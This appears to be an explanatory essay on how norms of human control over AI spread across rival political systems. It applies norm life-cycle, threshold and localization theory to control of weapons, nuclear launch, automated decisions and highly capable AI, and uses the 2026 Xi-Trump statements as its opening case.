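# How norms about keeping humans in control of AI spread across rival political systems

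## What a norm is and what human control can refer to

Human control of artificial intelligence (AI) is the principle that people decide what an AI system may do and can intervene or stop it. Governments with very different political systems endorse it, including some that are racing each other to build AI and disagree about whether to regulate it. According to the Chinese account, Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 that their countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). The same day, Trump told a wider gathering of Pacific Rim leaders in the city that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, 2026). He also acknowledged that the risks need careful management (IANS,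 *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks*, 2026).

The two governments have no treaty on human control that either could enforce against the other, so if anything guides them both, it is a shared sense of what a responsible government does with AI. Scholars of international relations call this a norm, and their work offers ways to tell a norm from a phrase that both sides merely find convenient.

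### Norms and their neighbours

A norm is usually defined as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", a definition from the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998). The actor may be a bus passenger, a physician or a state. In their account, norms differ from other kinds of rules in their "oughtness", a shared judgement that such actors should behave this way. *What Is . . . and Isn't . . . a Norm?* (Jurkovich 2019) turns the definition into a practical test. A norm needs an ought, a defined actor and a specific act. A community has to share it, and its parts have to be precise enough to identify a violator.

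Queuing at a bus stop easily passes the test. The actor is the passenger, the act is waiting one's turn, and others will object if someone walks to the front. The protection of diplomats is an international norm that also passes, because everyone knows that a host government should not harm or detain foreign envoys, even those of a country it is quarrelling with.

Many worthy statements fail the test because they don't specify who must act. Jurkovich gives the example of hunger. A community may agree that hunger is morally bad without agreeing on who must do what about it. The community then holds a moral principle, and shaming campaigns tend to fail because no one in particular is guilty. Krasner (1982), in *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences*, uses "principle" slightly differently, for beliefs about fact, causation and rectitude. He defines norms as standards of behaviour that consist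 of rights and obligations, and rules as the specific instructions for carrying them out. For diplomats, the principle might be that enemies need to be able to talk, the norm that hosts leave envoys alone, and one of the rules that police stay out of an embassy unless the ambassador lets them in. Many different rules can serve one norm, so governments can share a norm and still write very different regulations.

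A law does not prove that a norm exists either. Queuing for a bus is a norm that no parliament legislated. Conversely, international law makes states responsible for the right to food, but Jurkovich argues that this does not establish a norm that good states make sure their people have enough to eat. The distinction matters for AI because so much of its governance consists of written instruments. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) places these on a range from hard law (statutes and treaties) to soft law (recommendations, declarations, guidelines and codes of conduct). A text's place on that range describes its legal form but does not show whether any government feels obliged to follow it.

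Shared interest is harder to distinguish from a norm, since the two can produce identical behaviour for years. Krasner takes an example from the political scientist Robert Jervis. In Korea and other limited wars, the opposing sides kept to restraints such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, but they did so because they calculated that it was to their short-term advantage, and their behaviour changed when their interests and power did. A government that accepts a norm, by contrast, will give something up now in the expectation that others will do the same later, even where no specific obligation binds them. Susan Strange, the sceptic in the same debate, thought that this hardly ever happens, and that international arrangements collapse as soon as bargaining power or the perception of national interest shifts. States' behaviour can help settle this disagreement only when keeping to the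 standard conflicts with their interests. Neither Beijing nor Washington gains from an AI system that escapes its own operators, so their common language on control could, so far, reflect interest alone.

Finally, a norm differs from a habit. People put up umbrellas in the rain whatever their friends or neighbours do, as Cristina Bicchieri observes in the chapter *Diagnosing Norms*, and no one blames a person who prefers to get wet. Bicchieri calls this regularity a shared custom. Armies might always have had an officer confirm each target because the software was poor. If they drop the practice once the software improves, and no one objects, it was a habit rather than a norm.

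### How a norm becomes visible

Norms exist in people's judgements, so the evidence for them is always indirect. Finnemore and Sikkink point out that the same is true of interests and threats, which political scientists routinely study. Because norms concern what governments ought to do, they lead governments to justify their actions, and those justifications are evidence of the norms. In Finnemore and Sikkink's example, the United States explained at length why it felt compelled to keep using land mines in South Korea. It would have had nothing to explain without an emerging norm against mines, so the explanation showed that it recognised the norm.

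The example also shows why they distinguish a norm's existence from compliance with it. The United States kept using the mines, so a researcher who counted only compliance would have missed the norm. Defining the norm by compliance would also make it impossible to ask whether the norm had any effect.

Criticism is another sign of a norm. Breaking a norm brings disapproval or stigma, and keeping it brings praise, unless the norm is so well established that people take it for granted and do not react. So if no government comments on a practice, the reason may be that everyone accepts the norm or that there isn't one. Researchers can tell which by finding a case where someone broke the supposed norm and checking how others reacted.

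Concealment can also be evidence that a norm holds. Krasner notes that states bug embassies and give their spies diplomatic cover, and he takes the secrecy of these acts as a sign that the basic norm is not under challenge. By contrast, Iran's government openly attacked the norm itself when it approved the seizure of American diplomats. But concealment is good evidence only where hiding serves no purpose except to avoid blame. Spies would hide in any case, because a spy whom everyone recognises is of little use, and armies keep their weapons software secret for reasons unrelated to shame.

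Governments can agree on a text and still disagree about the norm behind it. In the 1970s, trade negotiators wrote special treatment for poorer countries into a system whose basic norm was equal treatment of all parties. In Krasner's account, the industrialised countries regarded this as a temporary departure that would lapse as the poorer countries developed, while speakers for the Third World regarded it as the beginning of a different order, with redistribution and equity as its norms. To know which norm a government has accepted, we therefore have to read what it says about the rule as well as the rule itself.

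Norms vary in strength and reach. Some are regional, and most pass through stages from a campaign to general acceptance, so it is usually more useful to ask who accepts a norm and how strong it is than whether it exists.

### Four objects of human control

Finnemore and Sikkink warn against treating "sovereignty" or "slavery" as if each were a single norm, when each was a collection of norms and practices whose mix changed over time. "Human control" invites the same mistake. Officials use the phrase, or close relatives of it, about at least four different things, and a government can honour one of the resulting duties while it ignores the others. In the form that supporters give them, the duties are roughly these:

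| Object of control | Duty | Who bears it | What would breach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of weapons | People judge whether to use force and can call an attack off | States, through their commanders and operators | An attack that a machine decides on without human judgement |
| Nuclear launch | A person makes the decision to launch | The few states with nuclear weapons, through their leaders and chains of command | Giving an AI system the authority to launch |
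| Automated decisions about people | A competent person supervises the system and can overturn its results | The public body or company that uses the system, often together with its maker | Refusing someone a benefit on a machine's output that no one can review |
| Highly capable AI as such | People keep the ability to direct, correct and stop the system | Developers, and the governments with authority over them | Building or releasing a system without a tested way to stop it |

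It is clear who bears the duty over weapons, but not which acts the duty covers. Tallberg and colleagues describe lethal autonomous weapons as systems in which machines make autonomous decisions in warfare and battlefield targeting. In 2023 they reported that negotiators at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty body that discusses such weapons and decides by consensus, had produced only a preliminary working definition. While states disagree about what an autonomous weapon is, both sides can claim to be right when one accuses the other of breaching the duty.

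Changing the wording also changes the duty. The day after the Shenzhen meeting, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). "Military decisions" covers far more than weapons, since it could include supply planning and intelligence analysis. Being "involved" is also a much weaker requirement than control, because an officer who reads a summary after the machine has chosen is involved.

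Nuclear launch comes closest to satisfying Jurkovich's test, because the actors are few and known and only one act is forbidden. But a breach would be hard to detect. Launch authority is set out in command software and standing orders that outsiders may not inspect, so a state could hand part of it to a machine without anyone having the chance to object. It is also unclear whether a state breaches the duty if it uses an AI system to filter warning data. A leader still makes the decision, but relies on the system's account of events and has only minutes to question it. Supporters of the duty do not all agree on whether this is acceptable.

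Decisions about people are by far the most common of the four, and the duty in these cases is usually called human oversight. Tallberg and colleagues report that governments already use AI to judge eligibility for welfare, flag possible fraud, profile suspects and assess risks, and they give two examples of failures. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, meant to detect mistaken social security payments, produced so many false claims that the government had to rescind 400,000 debts. In the Netherlands, an algorithm led to wrongful demands that families repay child benefits, which pushed tens of thousands of them into poverty. The government eventually resigned. Officials could have stopped either system at any time, so neither was out of control in the sense that worries people about superhuman machines.

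The other worry, which specialists call loss of control, concerns systems so capable that people can no longer direct, correct or stop them. It fits the definition of a norm least well, because losing control is an outcome and a norm needs an act that someone performs or omits. A government that wants a norm here has to define the breach as something a developer did or failed to do before the system went wrong, such as not testing the means of shutting it down or giving it powers that no one could take back. In his sentence in Shenzhen, Xi named two actors, China and the United States, and an aim, but no act whose omission would count as a violation. The sentence is therefore closer to a principle than to a norm on Jurkovich's test.

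Vocabulary also makes it harder to identify what humans are supposed to control. In September 2026 the White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Researchers generally reserve "superintelligence" for systems that far exceed human ability. If the word comes to mean AI in general, a promise to control super intelligence could refer to one of those future systems or to a program that sorts benefit claims.

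### Control by humans, by states and by companies

The phrase "human control" excludes control by machines but leaves open which humans should have control. State control is a government's power to direct, license or shut down the AI systems on its territory and the firms that make them. Company control is a firm's power, as the owner of a system, to change it through updates and cut off customers. Either can exist without human control. A firm may hold every legal right to a model whose behaviour it cannot reliably predict or correct, and a state may license that firm without anyone supervising what the model does. A hobbyist who runs a small open model on a home computer, watches what it does and can shut it down has human control over it without the involvement of a government or company.

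A government can use "human control" to mean its own authority, or it can assume that the manufacturer will provide the control. Human control also does not require the people in charge to be accountable or decent, so a dictator who personally approves every arrest an algorithm proposes has satisfied the duty of oversight, at least in form.

Suppose a ministry can switch off every AI system in the country within minutes, but lets one of them decide benefit claims without any official reviewing the results. State control is almost complete, and the companies that supplied the software have little say. The ministry only partly meets the duty to be able to stop, direct and correct highly capable AI. It can stop a system, but only if someone notices that it needs stopping, and directing or correcting a system takes more than a switch. These arrangements don't determine whether humans control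 weapons or nuclear launch.

The duty of oversight, though, is not met for any claim. A family that the system wrongly refuses in March gains nothing from having a switch available, just as the Australian government's power to halt Robodebt did nothing for people with false debts until the government used it. Using the switch would also stop payments to everyone whose claim the system had judged correctly. Hiring a clerk would not help if the clerk had to approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day, at about fourteen seconds each. A person would be present but would have no real opportunity to overturn anything.

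Whether the ministry is breaking a norm or only behaving badly depends on the society around it. The best evidence would be how the ministry answers a critic. If it falsely claims that officials check every case, it is acknowledging the norm while hiding that it broke it. If it replies that the software makes fewer mistakes than the clerks did and needs no review, it is disputing the norm itself. If no one in the country ever thinks to ask whether officials check the cases, the norm may not exist there.

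## The norm life cycle and how to recognise a cascade

A critic can hold a ministry to a norm of human oversight only if the norm has reached that country. In a 1998 article, Finnemore and Sikkink set out the norm life cycle, one of the most influential accounts of how norms spread between states. They divide the process into three stages, which are emergence, cascade and internalization. Different people drive each stage, for different reasons and by different means.

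### From campaign to habit

A norm emerges because somebody campaigns for it. Finnemore and Sikkink call this person a norm entrepreneur, and their example is Henry Dunant, a Swiss banker who helped found what became the Red Cross because of his experience at the battle of Solferino in 1859. Dunant wanted armies to treat medical staff and the wounded as neutral. Commanders were used to treating captured doctors as spoils of war, so he and his colleagues had to persuade them that sparing the wounded was compatible with their war aims.

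Persuasion by norm entrepreneurs is the main mechanism of this stage. Finnemore and Sikkink argue that these entrepreneurs' motives are hard to explain without empathy, altruism or sincere belief in the cause. Entrepreneurs also need an organisation to work from, and its staff affect what they can promote. Economists at the World Bank, for example, resisted norms about poverty and basic needs because they could not quantify many of the costs and benefits.

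Once enough states have accepted a norm, others follow quickly, often without any campaign at home. The start of this rapid spread is called the tipping point, and the spread itself is a norm cascade. The norm now spreads mainly through socialization, in which states that already accept it praise those that join and censure those that stay out, sometimes with material rewards or sanctions. International organisations and campaign networks add to the pressure. Governments give way largely for the sake of their standing, and may do so without believing in the norm. They want other states to regard them as legitimate, partly because their own citizens notice what foreigners think of them. They also want to belong, and their leaders want to think well of themselves.

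A norm is internalized when people stop arguing about it. Few now debate whether women should vote or whether medics should have immunity in war. This happens largely through habit, helped by professional training. Doctors, soldiers and lawyers learn what to value along with how to do their jobs, and they take those values into government. A norm of human control would have reached this stage if engineers built in a means of stopping a system without being asked, and thought it odd if anyone asked why.

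The spread of women's suffrage shows how the pace changes between the stages. Twenty countries adopted it between 1848, when campaigners met at Seneca Falls, New York, and 1930, about one every four years. About forty-eight more adopted it in the next twenty years. Every country that adopted it before 1930 did so under strong pressure from its own suffrage organisations, but afterwards countries adopted it without any domestic pressure.

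### The tipping point and the ban on land mines

When Finnemore and Sikkink wrote, no one had a theory of why norms tip or could predict when one would. They tentatively proposed two conditions. First, tipping rarely happens before about a third of all states have adopted the norm, which would be about 64 of today's 193 United Nations members. Second, a cascade requires adoption by some critical states, meaning those without whose acceptance the norm cannot achieve its purpose.

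The campaign against anti-personnel land mines met both conditions in 1997. Campaigners had mobilised support with graphic pictures of what mines do to people, and by May about 60 states, roughly a third, backed a ban. In the middle of the year France and Britain, which both produced mines, came out in favour of a treaty. Their support counted for more than that of a country that neither made nor used mines. South Africa under Nelson Mandela was influential because of its moral stature, especially among other African governments. That December 124 states, by Finnemore and Sikkink's count, signed the treaty in Ottawa. The norm spread even though the United States, which had at first supported a ban, refused to join.

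The case fits the model well, but it can't show which condition mattered, because the count reached a third at almost the same time as France and Britain changed position. The account also ends in 1998, too early to show how long the norm would hold. A third is better understood as a minimum than as a trigger, since nothing in the evidence implies that the sixty-fourth signature causes the remaining states to sign.

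Subject matter probably helped too. Finnemore and Sikkink cite the argument that norms spread most easily when they protect vulnerable people from bodily harm and the chain from cause to injury is short. This would explain why the campaigns against slavery and for women's suffrage succeeded while a powerful temperance campaign, organised by many of the same people, never reached a tipping point. If so, a norm about losing control of future AI systems may be harder to spread, because there are no victims yet to show people.

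The four objects of human control also have different critical states. For nuclear launch, they are the states with nuclear weapons. If sixty-four governments without such weapons promised never to let a machine launch one, the danger would be the same. For highly capable AI, the critical states are the few whose companies can build it. Hardly any state is critical to the norm that officials should review benefit decisions, because a government that requires this review protects its own residents whatever other governments do.

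### Why cascades are fragile

The sociology paper *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) had already described a mechanism for tipping. It studied choices, such as whether to join a riot or a strike, that depend on how many others have already made them. A person acts once enough others have acted for the benefits to outweigh the drawbacks, and that number of others is the person's threshold.

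In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person will riot once a certain number of others are rioting. That number is the person's threshold, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break the window, but nobody would join.

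In general, let r(t) be the share of the crowd rioting at time t, and F(x) the share of people whose threshold is x or less. Then

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

and the process stops when F(r) = r. In the original crowd, one rioter is 1 per cent of the people and 2 per cent have thresholds that low, so the riot grows. In the altered crowd only 1 per cent do, so it has already stopped.

The result also holds for less artificial crowds. Granovetter tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If their standard deviation is just under 12.2, about six people riot, and if it is slightly larger, nearly everyone does. He also calculated what happens when crowds of 100 form at random in a city where people's thresholds are evenly spread. About half of these crowds produce no rioters or only one, because they happen to lack an instigator or a first follower.

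A newspaper would describe the crowd that rioted as radicals and the other crowd as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both. Granovetter warned against inferring people's convictions from the outcome, and the warning applies equally to governments. If a declaration on AI stalls after a few signatures, most of the remaining governments may have been willing to sign if slightly more had signed first. When almost every government signs, many may have done so only because the rest had.

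The same model helps to explain why critical states matter. Suppose a person with a threshold of 50 per cent sees 48 out of 100 people rioting, and so stays out. If 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of those friends are rioting, and each friend counts double, the person in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120. That is 52.5 per cent, so the person joins. South Africa's support for the mine ban may have influenced its neighbours in this way. Rioters who leave may also prompt others to leave, which Granovetter calls a reverse bandwagon.

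Real cascades may be sturdier than the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a little randomness in how individuals behave can make the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the crowd. For instance, if one of the two people with threshold 2 happens to act early, the gap closes and everyone else follows. Governments, unlike strangers in a square, can also make their commitments conditional. Many treaties take effect only after a set number of states have ratified them, so the first to ratify does not risk being bound alone.

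### Disputes, opponents and decay

The most common criticism of the life cycle is that it runs in one direction. Finnemore and Sikkink did say that many norms never reach a tipping point, but their model has no stage after internalization. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2013) add in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that in such models, conflict over a norm largely disappears once it passes the tipping point. Bloomfield (2015) argues in *Norm antipreneurs and theorising resistance to normative change* that this led researchers to study successes and to treat a norm's content as fixed while it spread, although local actors often reshape a norm to suit themselves, a process called localization.

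Bloomfield prefers to think of norms as changing in repeated cycles, and borrows an example from the political scientist Wayne Sandholtz. For centuries victorious armies routinely plundered. After Napoleon's defeat in 1815, Britain argued successfully against plundering France in return, and states later wrote the prohibition into treaties. The Nazis then looted Europe. In 1945 the Soviet Union wanted to plunder Germany, the Western allies objected, and the rule became stronger. The life cycle can describe one round of this kind of history, but that is no reason to expect the round to be the last.

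The ban on torture is the usual example of a norm in decay. *Norm regress* (McKeown, 2007) described how, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, officials in George W. Bush's administration reinterpreted the obligations of the United States and presented torture as a necessary weapon against terrorism. Many Americans came to accept it. McKeown concluded that the norm was in a crisis of legitimacy inside the country, and that further torture by liberal states might cause the same crisis for the international norm.

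The political scientist Charli Carpenter was not convinced by McKeown's later article on the subject. In a review for Duck of Minerva, *Death to Norms* (2012), Carpenter argued that the American public's indifference was the wrong evidence, because the strength of an international norm depends on how other states react. Carpenter added that a violator might lose its moral authority while the norm stays intact.

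*Breaking the Ban* (Schmidt and Sikkink, 2019) examined those reactions. The United States had held at least 119 prisoners in a secret programme with the help of forty foreign governments and Hong Kong. Yet no state withdrew from any of the three treaties against torture, and the main UN convention grew from just over 120 parties in 2000 to 162 in 2017. Twenty-six countries formally objected to reservations that seemed to undermine the convention, which few had done before. *Contesting the International Illegitimacy of Torture* (2014) likewise found little evidence that a core group of states had accepted the administration's position by the time it left office.

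The norm did suffer some damage that the number of treaty members does not show. Ten of the forty-odd new parties refused to recognise the committee that monitors the convention, compared with five of the earlier ones, and states that had helped the American programme appear to have committed more abuses afterwards. McKeown was right that a norm can weaken after it has seemed secure, but one very powerful violator did not reverse the cascade.

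Other opponents, whom Bloomfield calls "norm antipreneurs", defend an existing order against a new norm. Entrepreneurs have to show that present arrangements are wrong and then offer a workable replacement. An antipreneur can defeat them at either step, by calling the complaint alarmist or the replacement untried. Procedure often helps antipreneurs too. The International Whaling Commission can change its quotas only by a three-quarters vote, so opponents of whaling recruited friendly states, and membership rose from 17 in 1979 to 39 in 1982, when the commission voted to stop commercial hunting. The same rule now protects the ban. In 2015 the commission had 89 members, split about evenly, so the whaling states would have needed about 89 new members, all voting with them, to lift the ban. Bloomfield puts the number at 45, but that would give them only two thirds of the vote.

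The political scientist Clifford Bob argued that rival campaigns use much the same tactics. Bloomfield replies that Bob studied disputes over guns and sexuality, where there was little established international law to defend. Antipreneurs can lose, as the whaling states did in 1982, but their advantage should be greatest in bodies that decide by consensus, such as the CCW, where one determined party can hold up a text.

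Opposition does not always weaken a norm. According to Deitelhoff and Zimmermann, the effect depends on what the parties dispute. In a dispute about application, they accept the norm but disagree about whether it covers a particular case or what it requires there. For example, two governments might disagree about whether an automatic missile-defence system is under meaningful human control. Such disputes usually make the norm more precise. In a dispute about validity, the parties disagree about whether anyone should follow the norm at all, which tends to weaken it. A government disputes validity if it argues that machines should choose targets because they make fewer mistakes.

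Bloomfield finds the division too neat, because a new norm needs precedents and a dispute over how to apply it can prevent them from being set. In 2007 Western states wanted the UN Security Council to apply the responsibility to protect, a new norm against mass atrocities, to the conflict in Darfur. China held the norm back without rejecting it, by arguing that states still understood the concept differently and that the Council should not invoke it until they agreed.

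Later research partly accommodates this objection. Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues (2023), in *International Norm Disputes*, compared six norms, among them the bans on torture and commercial whaling and the historical rules on privateering and the slave trade. They found that a norm stays robust through disputes over how to apply it, as long as those disputes do not become permanent. In the contemporary cases, opponents moved on to attacking the norm's validity when they thought the international institutions treated them unfairly. The institution's degree of hierarchy may also matter. Lesch, Zimmermann and Deitelhoff (2024), in *Contestation from Within*, found that the International Criminal Court's strongly hierarchical setting increased frustration over the duty to prosecute, while the looser setting of the human rights treaty bodies helped keep disputes over torture from spreading.

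It can be hard to tell whether a dispute is about how a norm applies or about whether it is valid. Schmidt and Sikkink conclude that American officials covertly attacked the validity of the ban on torture when they argued that it might not cover suspected terrorists in an emergency. The officials seemed to be disputing only how the ban applied, but the ban allows no exceptions. A government that accepts human control "except in emergencies" may be doing the same if the norm it accepted allows no exceptions.

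### Four signs of a cascade

Governments can repeat a phrase for years without a cascade. Four signs, taken together, help to tell the difference.

A cascade needs enough states to adopt a norm, and a government that endorses human control in five declarations counts only once. The states also have to adopt the same norm. If 30 accept a duty to review benefit decisions and 40 others accept a duty to keep people in charge of weapons, neither norm is close to a third of the world's states, although 70 governments have endorsed "human control". Even within one field, governments may agree on a justification but not on what it requires them to do. *Alternate Endings of Norm Contestation* (Stimmer, 2025) uses this distinction to classify how disputes over norms end.

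Critical states have to be among the adopters. Naming them before looking at the list of signatures avoids mistaking whichever important states signed for the critical ones. In the case of the land mine treaty, France and Britain qualified as critical because they made mines, but the United States, which was still using mines in Korea, stayed out. Finnemore and Sikkink do not say how many critical states a norm can do without.

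In a cascade, later adopters should be imitating earlier ones. Many governments may write similar sentences in the same year only because the same new technology has alarmed them all. Imitation is a more likely explanation when a state adopts a norm that nobody at home was demanding, as happened with women's suffrage after 1930, or adopts it soon after states it regards as its peers. The handbook chapter *Quantitative Approaches and Theory Evaluation in Norms Research* recommends event history analysis for such questions. This statistical method estimates how likely each state is to adopt a norm in a given year. Researchers can use it to check whether earlier adoptions elsewhere raise that likelihood after accounting for the state's own circumstances.

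Finally, if a norm still holds, governments that violate it should hide what they do or make excuses for it. While the secret American prisons were operating, Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice said that the United States did not "permit, tolerate, or condone torture under any circumstances", and in 2006 the government formed a group of experts to speak at public events abroad in defence of its treatment of detainees, so it still thought it had to answer to the norm. It is more worrying when a government breaks a norm openly, says it is right to do so, and meets no objection. For this reason Carpenter wondered whether human rights activists were wise to press the Obama administration to clarify its policy on killing terrorism suspects, since it might respond by openly claiming the right to kill them.

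## Norm localization and how it differs from adoption in name only

A researcher counting the states that have adopted a norm has to decide how to classify governments that rewrote it first. Some of these governments follow their new version, while others rewrote the norm so that it would require nothing of them. *How Ideas Spread* (2004), by the political scientist Amitav Acharya, calls one kind of rewriting norm localization, in which local actors rework a foreign norm until it fits closely with their existing beliefs and practices. Acharya thought that most disputes over foreign norms end this way, rather than in wholesale acceptance or outright refusal. The article describes the process in detail, but it compares only two cases, so it can't show how common localization is.

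### How local actors rebuild a norm

Acharya took the idea of localization from historians of Southeast Asia. The Dutch historian Jacob van Leur argued that local rulers had sought out Indian ideas about religion and kingship because these raised their authority, whereas earlier historians held that conquerors or merchants had brought them. Rulers associated themselves with the Hindu figure of a universal sovereign, which local belief lacked, but kept the older belief that a ruler's strength came from an inborn spiritual energy. Similarly, Thai shrines placed Buddhist deities beside the local spirits people already worshipped.

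Local actors first select a foreign norm that looks useful. They then prune it by dropping the parts that conflict with existing beliefs, and graft the rest onto a norm they already have about the same subject. Campaigners against chemical weapons, for example, built on a much older norm against poison. Outsiders can graft too, but in localization local people do most of the adapting, and the content of the norm changes. Local practice also changes, but the community's most important norms stay in place.

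Localization has four steps, and each depends on a condition. It usually begins with resistance, because officials doubt that the norm is useful and fear that it will undermine their existing institutions. They get past this stage only if some of them come to see the norm as a way to strengthen those institutions. For that to happen, people must still respect the institutions but find them inadequate for some new problem. If people thought the institutions were harmful, they might prefer to replace them.

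Next, local advocates, whom Acharya calls insider proponents, take up the norm and explain its value to a local audience. They need a reputation of their own and will fail if people see them as stooges of a foreign power. A society that thinks of itself as unique is also more likely to localize a norm, since it will be used to adapting what it borrows.

The third step, pruning and grafting, requires an existing norm that the foreign norm can supplement without replacing. In the final step, the community builds new institutions or practices from the combined norms. Acharya argues that this step requires a local tradition that can win recognition abroad through its association with the foreign norm.

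### Two proposals to the Association of Southeast Asian Nations

Acharya tested the theory on the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), which in the 1990s considered proposals based on two outside norms. ASEAN localized the norm of common security and resisted the norm of humanitarian intervention.

Common security came from a 1982 report by an international commission led by the Swedish prime minister Olof Palme. States were to seek security with their rivals through inclusive institutions, arms control and confidence-building measures. The norm also linked peace between states to their domestic politics. Asian officials associated it with the Conference on Security and Cooperation in Europe, whose members had accepted binding military obligations and intrusive inspections. Between 1986 and 1990, Soviet, Canadian and Australian leaders each proposed something similar for the Asia-Pacific.

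ASEAN's governments disliked the idea. They avoided military cooperation with one another and preferred informal understandings to legal commitments. Officially, they also wanted to minimise the role of outside powers in the region. Indonesia's former foreign minister Ali Alatas later said, "You cannot just take European institutions and plant them in Asia."

ASEAN-ISIS, a network of think tanks from five member countries, then helped rework the norm in discussions with Western scholars. They renamed it "cooperative security" and kept the principle of including everyone and the rejection of deterrence, but dropped the legal obligations and the link to domestic politics. What remained was easy to attach to ASEAN's existing refusal to become a military bloc and to an Indonesian doctrine of "regional resilience". When the network published its own proposals in 1991, the foreign plan looked like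 a local initiative.

The result was the ASEAN Regional Forum, which first met in 1994 and included China, Japan, Russia and the United States. It had no secretariat, its confidence-building measures were voluntary, and its ministers met only in ASEAN countries. Its planners replaced "conflict resolution" with "elaboration of approaches to conflicts" because the usual phrase sounded too Western and intrusive. But ASEAN had also made a real change by taking on security as a formal task and giving up the aim of keeping outside powers at a distance.

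Humanitarian intervention is the norm that outsiders may act, if necessary by force, when a government abuses its people or fails to protect them. Two politicians proposed much weaker versions of this norm around the time of the 1997 Asian financial crisis. Anwar Ibrahim, Malaysia's deputy prime minister, wanted ASEAN members to help one another with elections, legal reform and civil society. Surin Pitsuwan, Thailand's foreign minister, asked only that members be free to comment openly on a neighbour's domestic affairs when these affected other countries. Thai officials called this "flexible engagement" because they thought "constructive intervention" sounded too radical.

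Most members objected even to this, and Surin dropped the term at a meeting in Manila in July 1998. ASEAN did set up an informal process for monitoring members' economies and a group of three ministers to deal with crises, but told them to stay out of members' internal affairs.

Acharya explains the difference by comparing what each proposal threatened and who supported it. Cooperative security threatened the aim of keeping outsiders away, which already had critics inside ASEAN. Flexible engagement threatened non-interference, which nearly all members still valued and which Singapore's foreign minister credited with preventing any war between them. An established network supported cooperative security, while flexible engagement had the support of two politicians whose colleagues saw them as agents of the West. ASEAN could graft cooperative security onto existing norms, but it had none that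 suited flexible engagement. The forum also gave ASEAN a leading role across the Asia-Pacific. Opponents of flexible engagement feared that the proposal would anger China and wreck the forum.

All these differences favoured cooperative security, so the comparison cannot show which of them mattered most. It does count against the simple explanation that norms spread because powerful states back them. The United States at first opposed the multilateral forum that ASEAN later created, and Western governments wanted the more intrusive diplomacy that ASEAN refused.

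The survival of authoritarian governments is a more serious rival explanation. Such governments had good reason to fear comments on how they ruled, but a forum posed little threat once local actors had removed that subject from it. Acharya accepts that non-interference largely served to protect these governments, but argues that their interests had by then become part of the regional norm. He points out that Thailand and the Philippines stayed with the consensus although they wanted change, and takes this as evidence that the norm itself influenced governments. But ASEAN decided by consensus, so the two had little to gain from dissenting once they had lost the argument. The cases are good evidence that a foreign norm has to fit local conditions, which here included the rulers' interest in staying in power.

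### Rejection, subsidiarity, vernacularization and decoupling

Localization is easy to confuse with other responses to an outside norm. In outright rejection, local actors refuse the norm and leave their own unchanged. In displacement, the outside norm replaces the local one. A rejected norm may still leave traces, such as ASEAN's two new instruments, so a new committee or procedure does not prove that localization took place.

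Norm subsidiarity occurs when weaker states create norms to protect their autonomy or to correct their exclusion by stronger ones. Acharya introduced the term in 2011, and his main example is the 1955 Asia-Africa conference at Bandung, Indonesia. There, leaders headed by India's Jawaharlal Nehru promoted norms against Cold War alliances, especially the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization. Governments localize when they adapt an outside norm for use at home, and practise subsidiarity when they make a rule about how powerful states should treat weaker ones. The same government can do both, for instance by adapting a foreign rule on AI safety while demanding a say in the next one.

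The sociologist Peggy Levitt and the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry use the term "vernacularization" for the way people take up global ideas, such as women's human rights, and put them into the terms of their own communities. It resembles localization, but Levitt and Merry studied local organisations, whereas Acharya studied institutions created by states. In an interview published by the Wellesley Centers for Women (2008), Merry described an organisation in India that combined human rights with the ideas of Gandhi, Trotsky, socialism and the Indian women's movement. Such groups often do not mention the human rights convention, so a researcher who searched their leaflets for its official phrases could wrongly conclude that the norm had not reached them.

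Decoupling can produce the opposite error, because the official phrases are all there. The concept comes from research on organisations. Boxenbaum's *Isomorphism, Diffusion and Decoupling* reviews the claim, which goes back to the sociologists Meyer and Rowan, that organisations separate their formal structure from the work they do. A hospital might set up a safety committee because respectable hospitals have one, without changing how its wards work. A state decouples when it adopts a norm in words but doesn't change its practice. Officials may do this in good faith, working around a rule they believe in because it is too general for the cases they handle. But they then have a reason to avoid inspections, which would expose the gap.

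Localization changes what a norm requires. Decoupling, or adoption in name only, means formally adopting a norm without following it. A government can copy a foreign rule word for word and ignore it, rewrite the rule heavily and follow the new version, or rewrite it and then ignore its own version. Close resemblance to a foreign text is therefore poor evidence that a government intends to follow the rule.

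### Whether adaptation weakens a norm

Localization may preserve a norm in a new form, or it may remove the norm's substance. Acharya says that pruning must not compromise a norm's "core attributes", but he gives no method for identifying them. People can disagree about the core even in his own successful case. If the core of common security was that rivals should sit in the same institution, the ASEAN Regional Forum preserved it. A European arms negotiator might have said that the core was inspection, since a promise that no one can check offers little reassurance to an enemy. By that standard, ASEAN did not preserve the norm, even though it kept the meetings.

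The case against adaptation starts from the borrowers' motives. In Acharya's account, they take up a foreign norm because it will strengthen their own institutions and raise their standing. They therefore have most reason to remove the parts that would restrain them, and many norms exist to restrain the powerful. Ruland, in *Constructing Regionalism Domestically*, describes something similar in Indonesia after the financial crisis. People with influence over foreign policy increasingly championed European ideas of regional integration but blended them with older local views. The borrowed ideas gave new legitimacy to an existing ambition to make Indonesia a regional leader with a major role in global politics.

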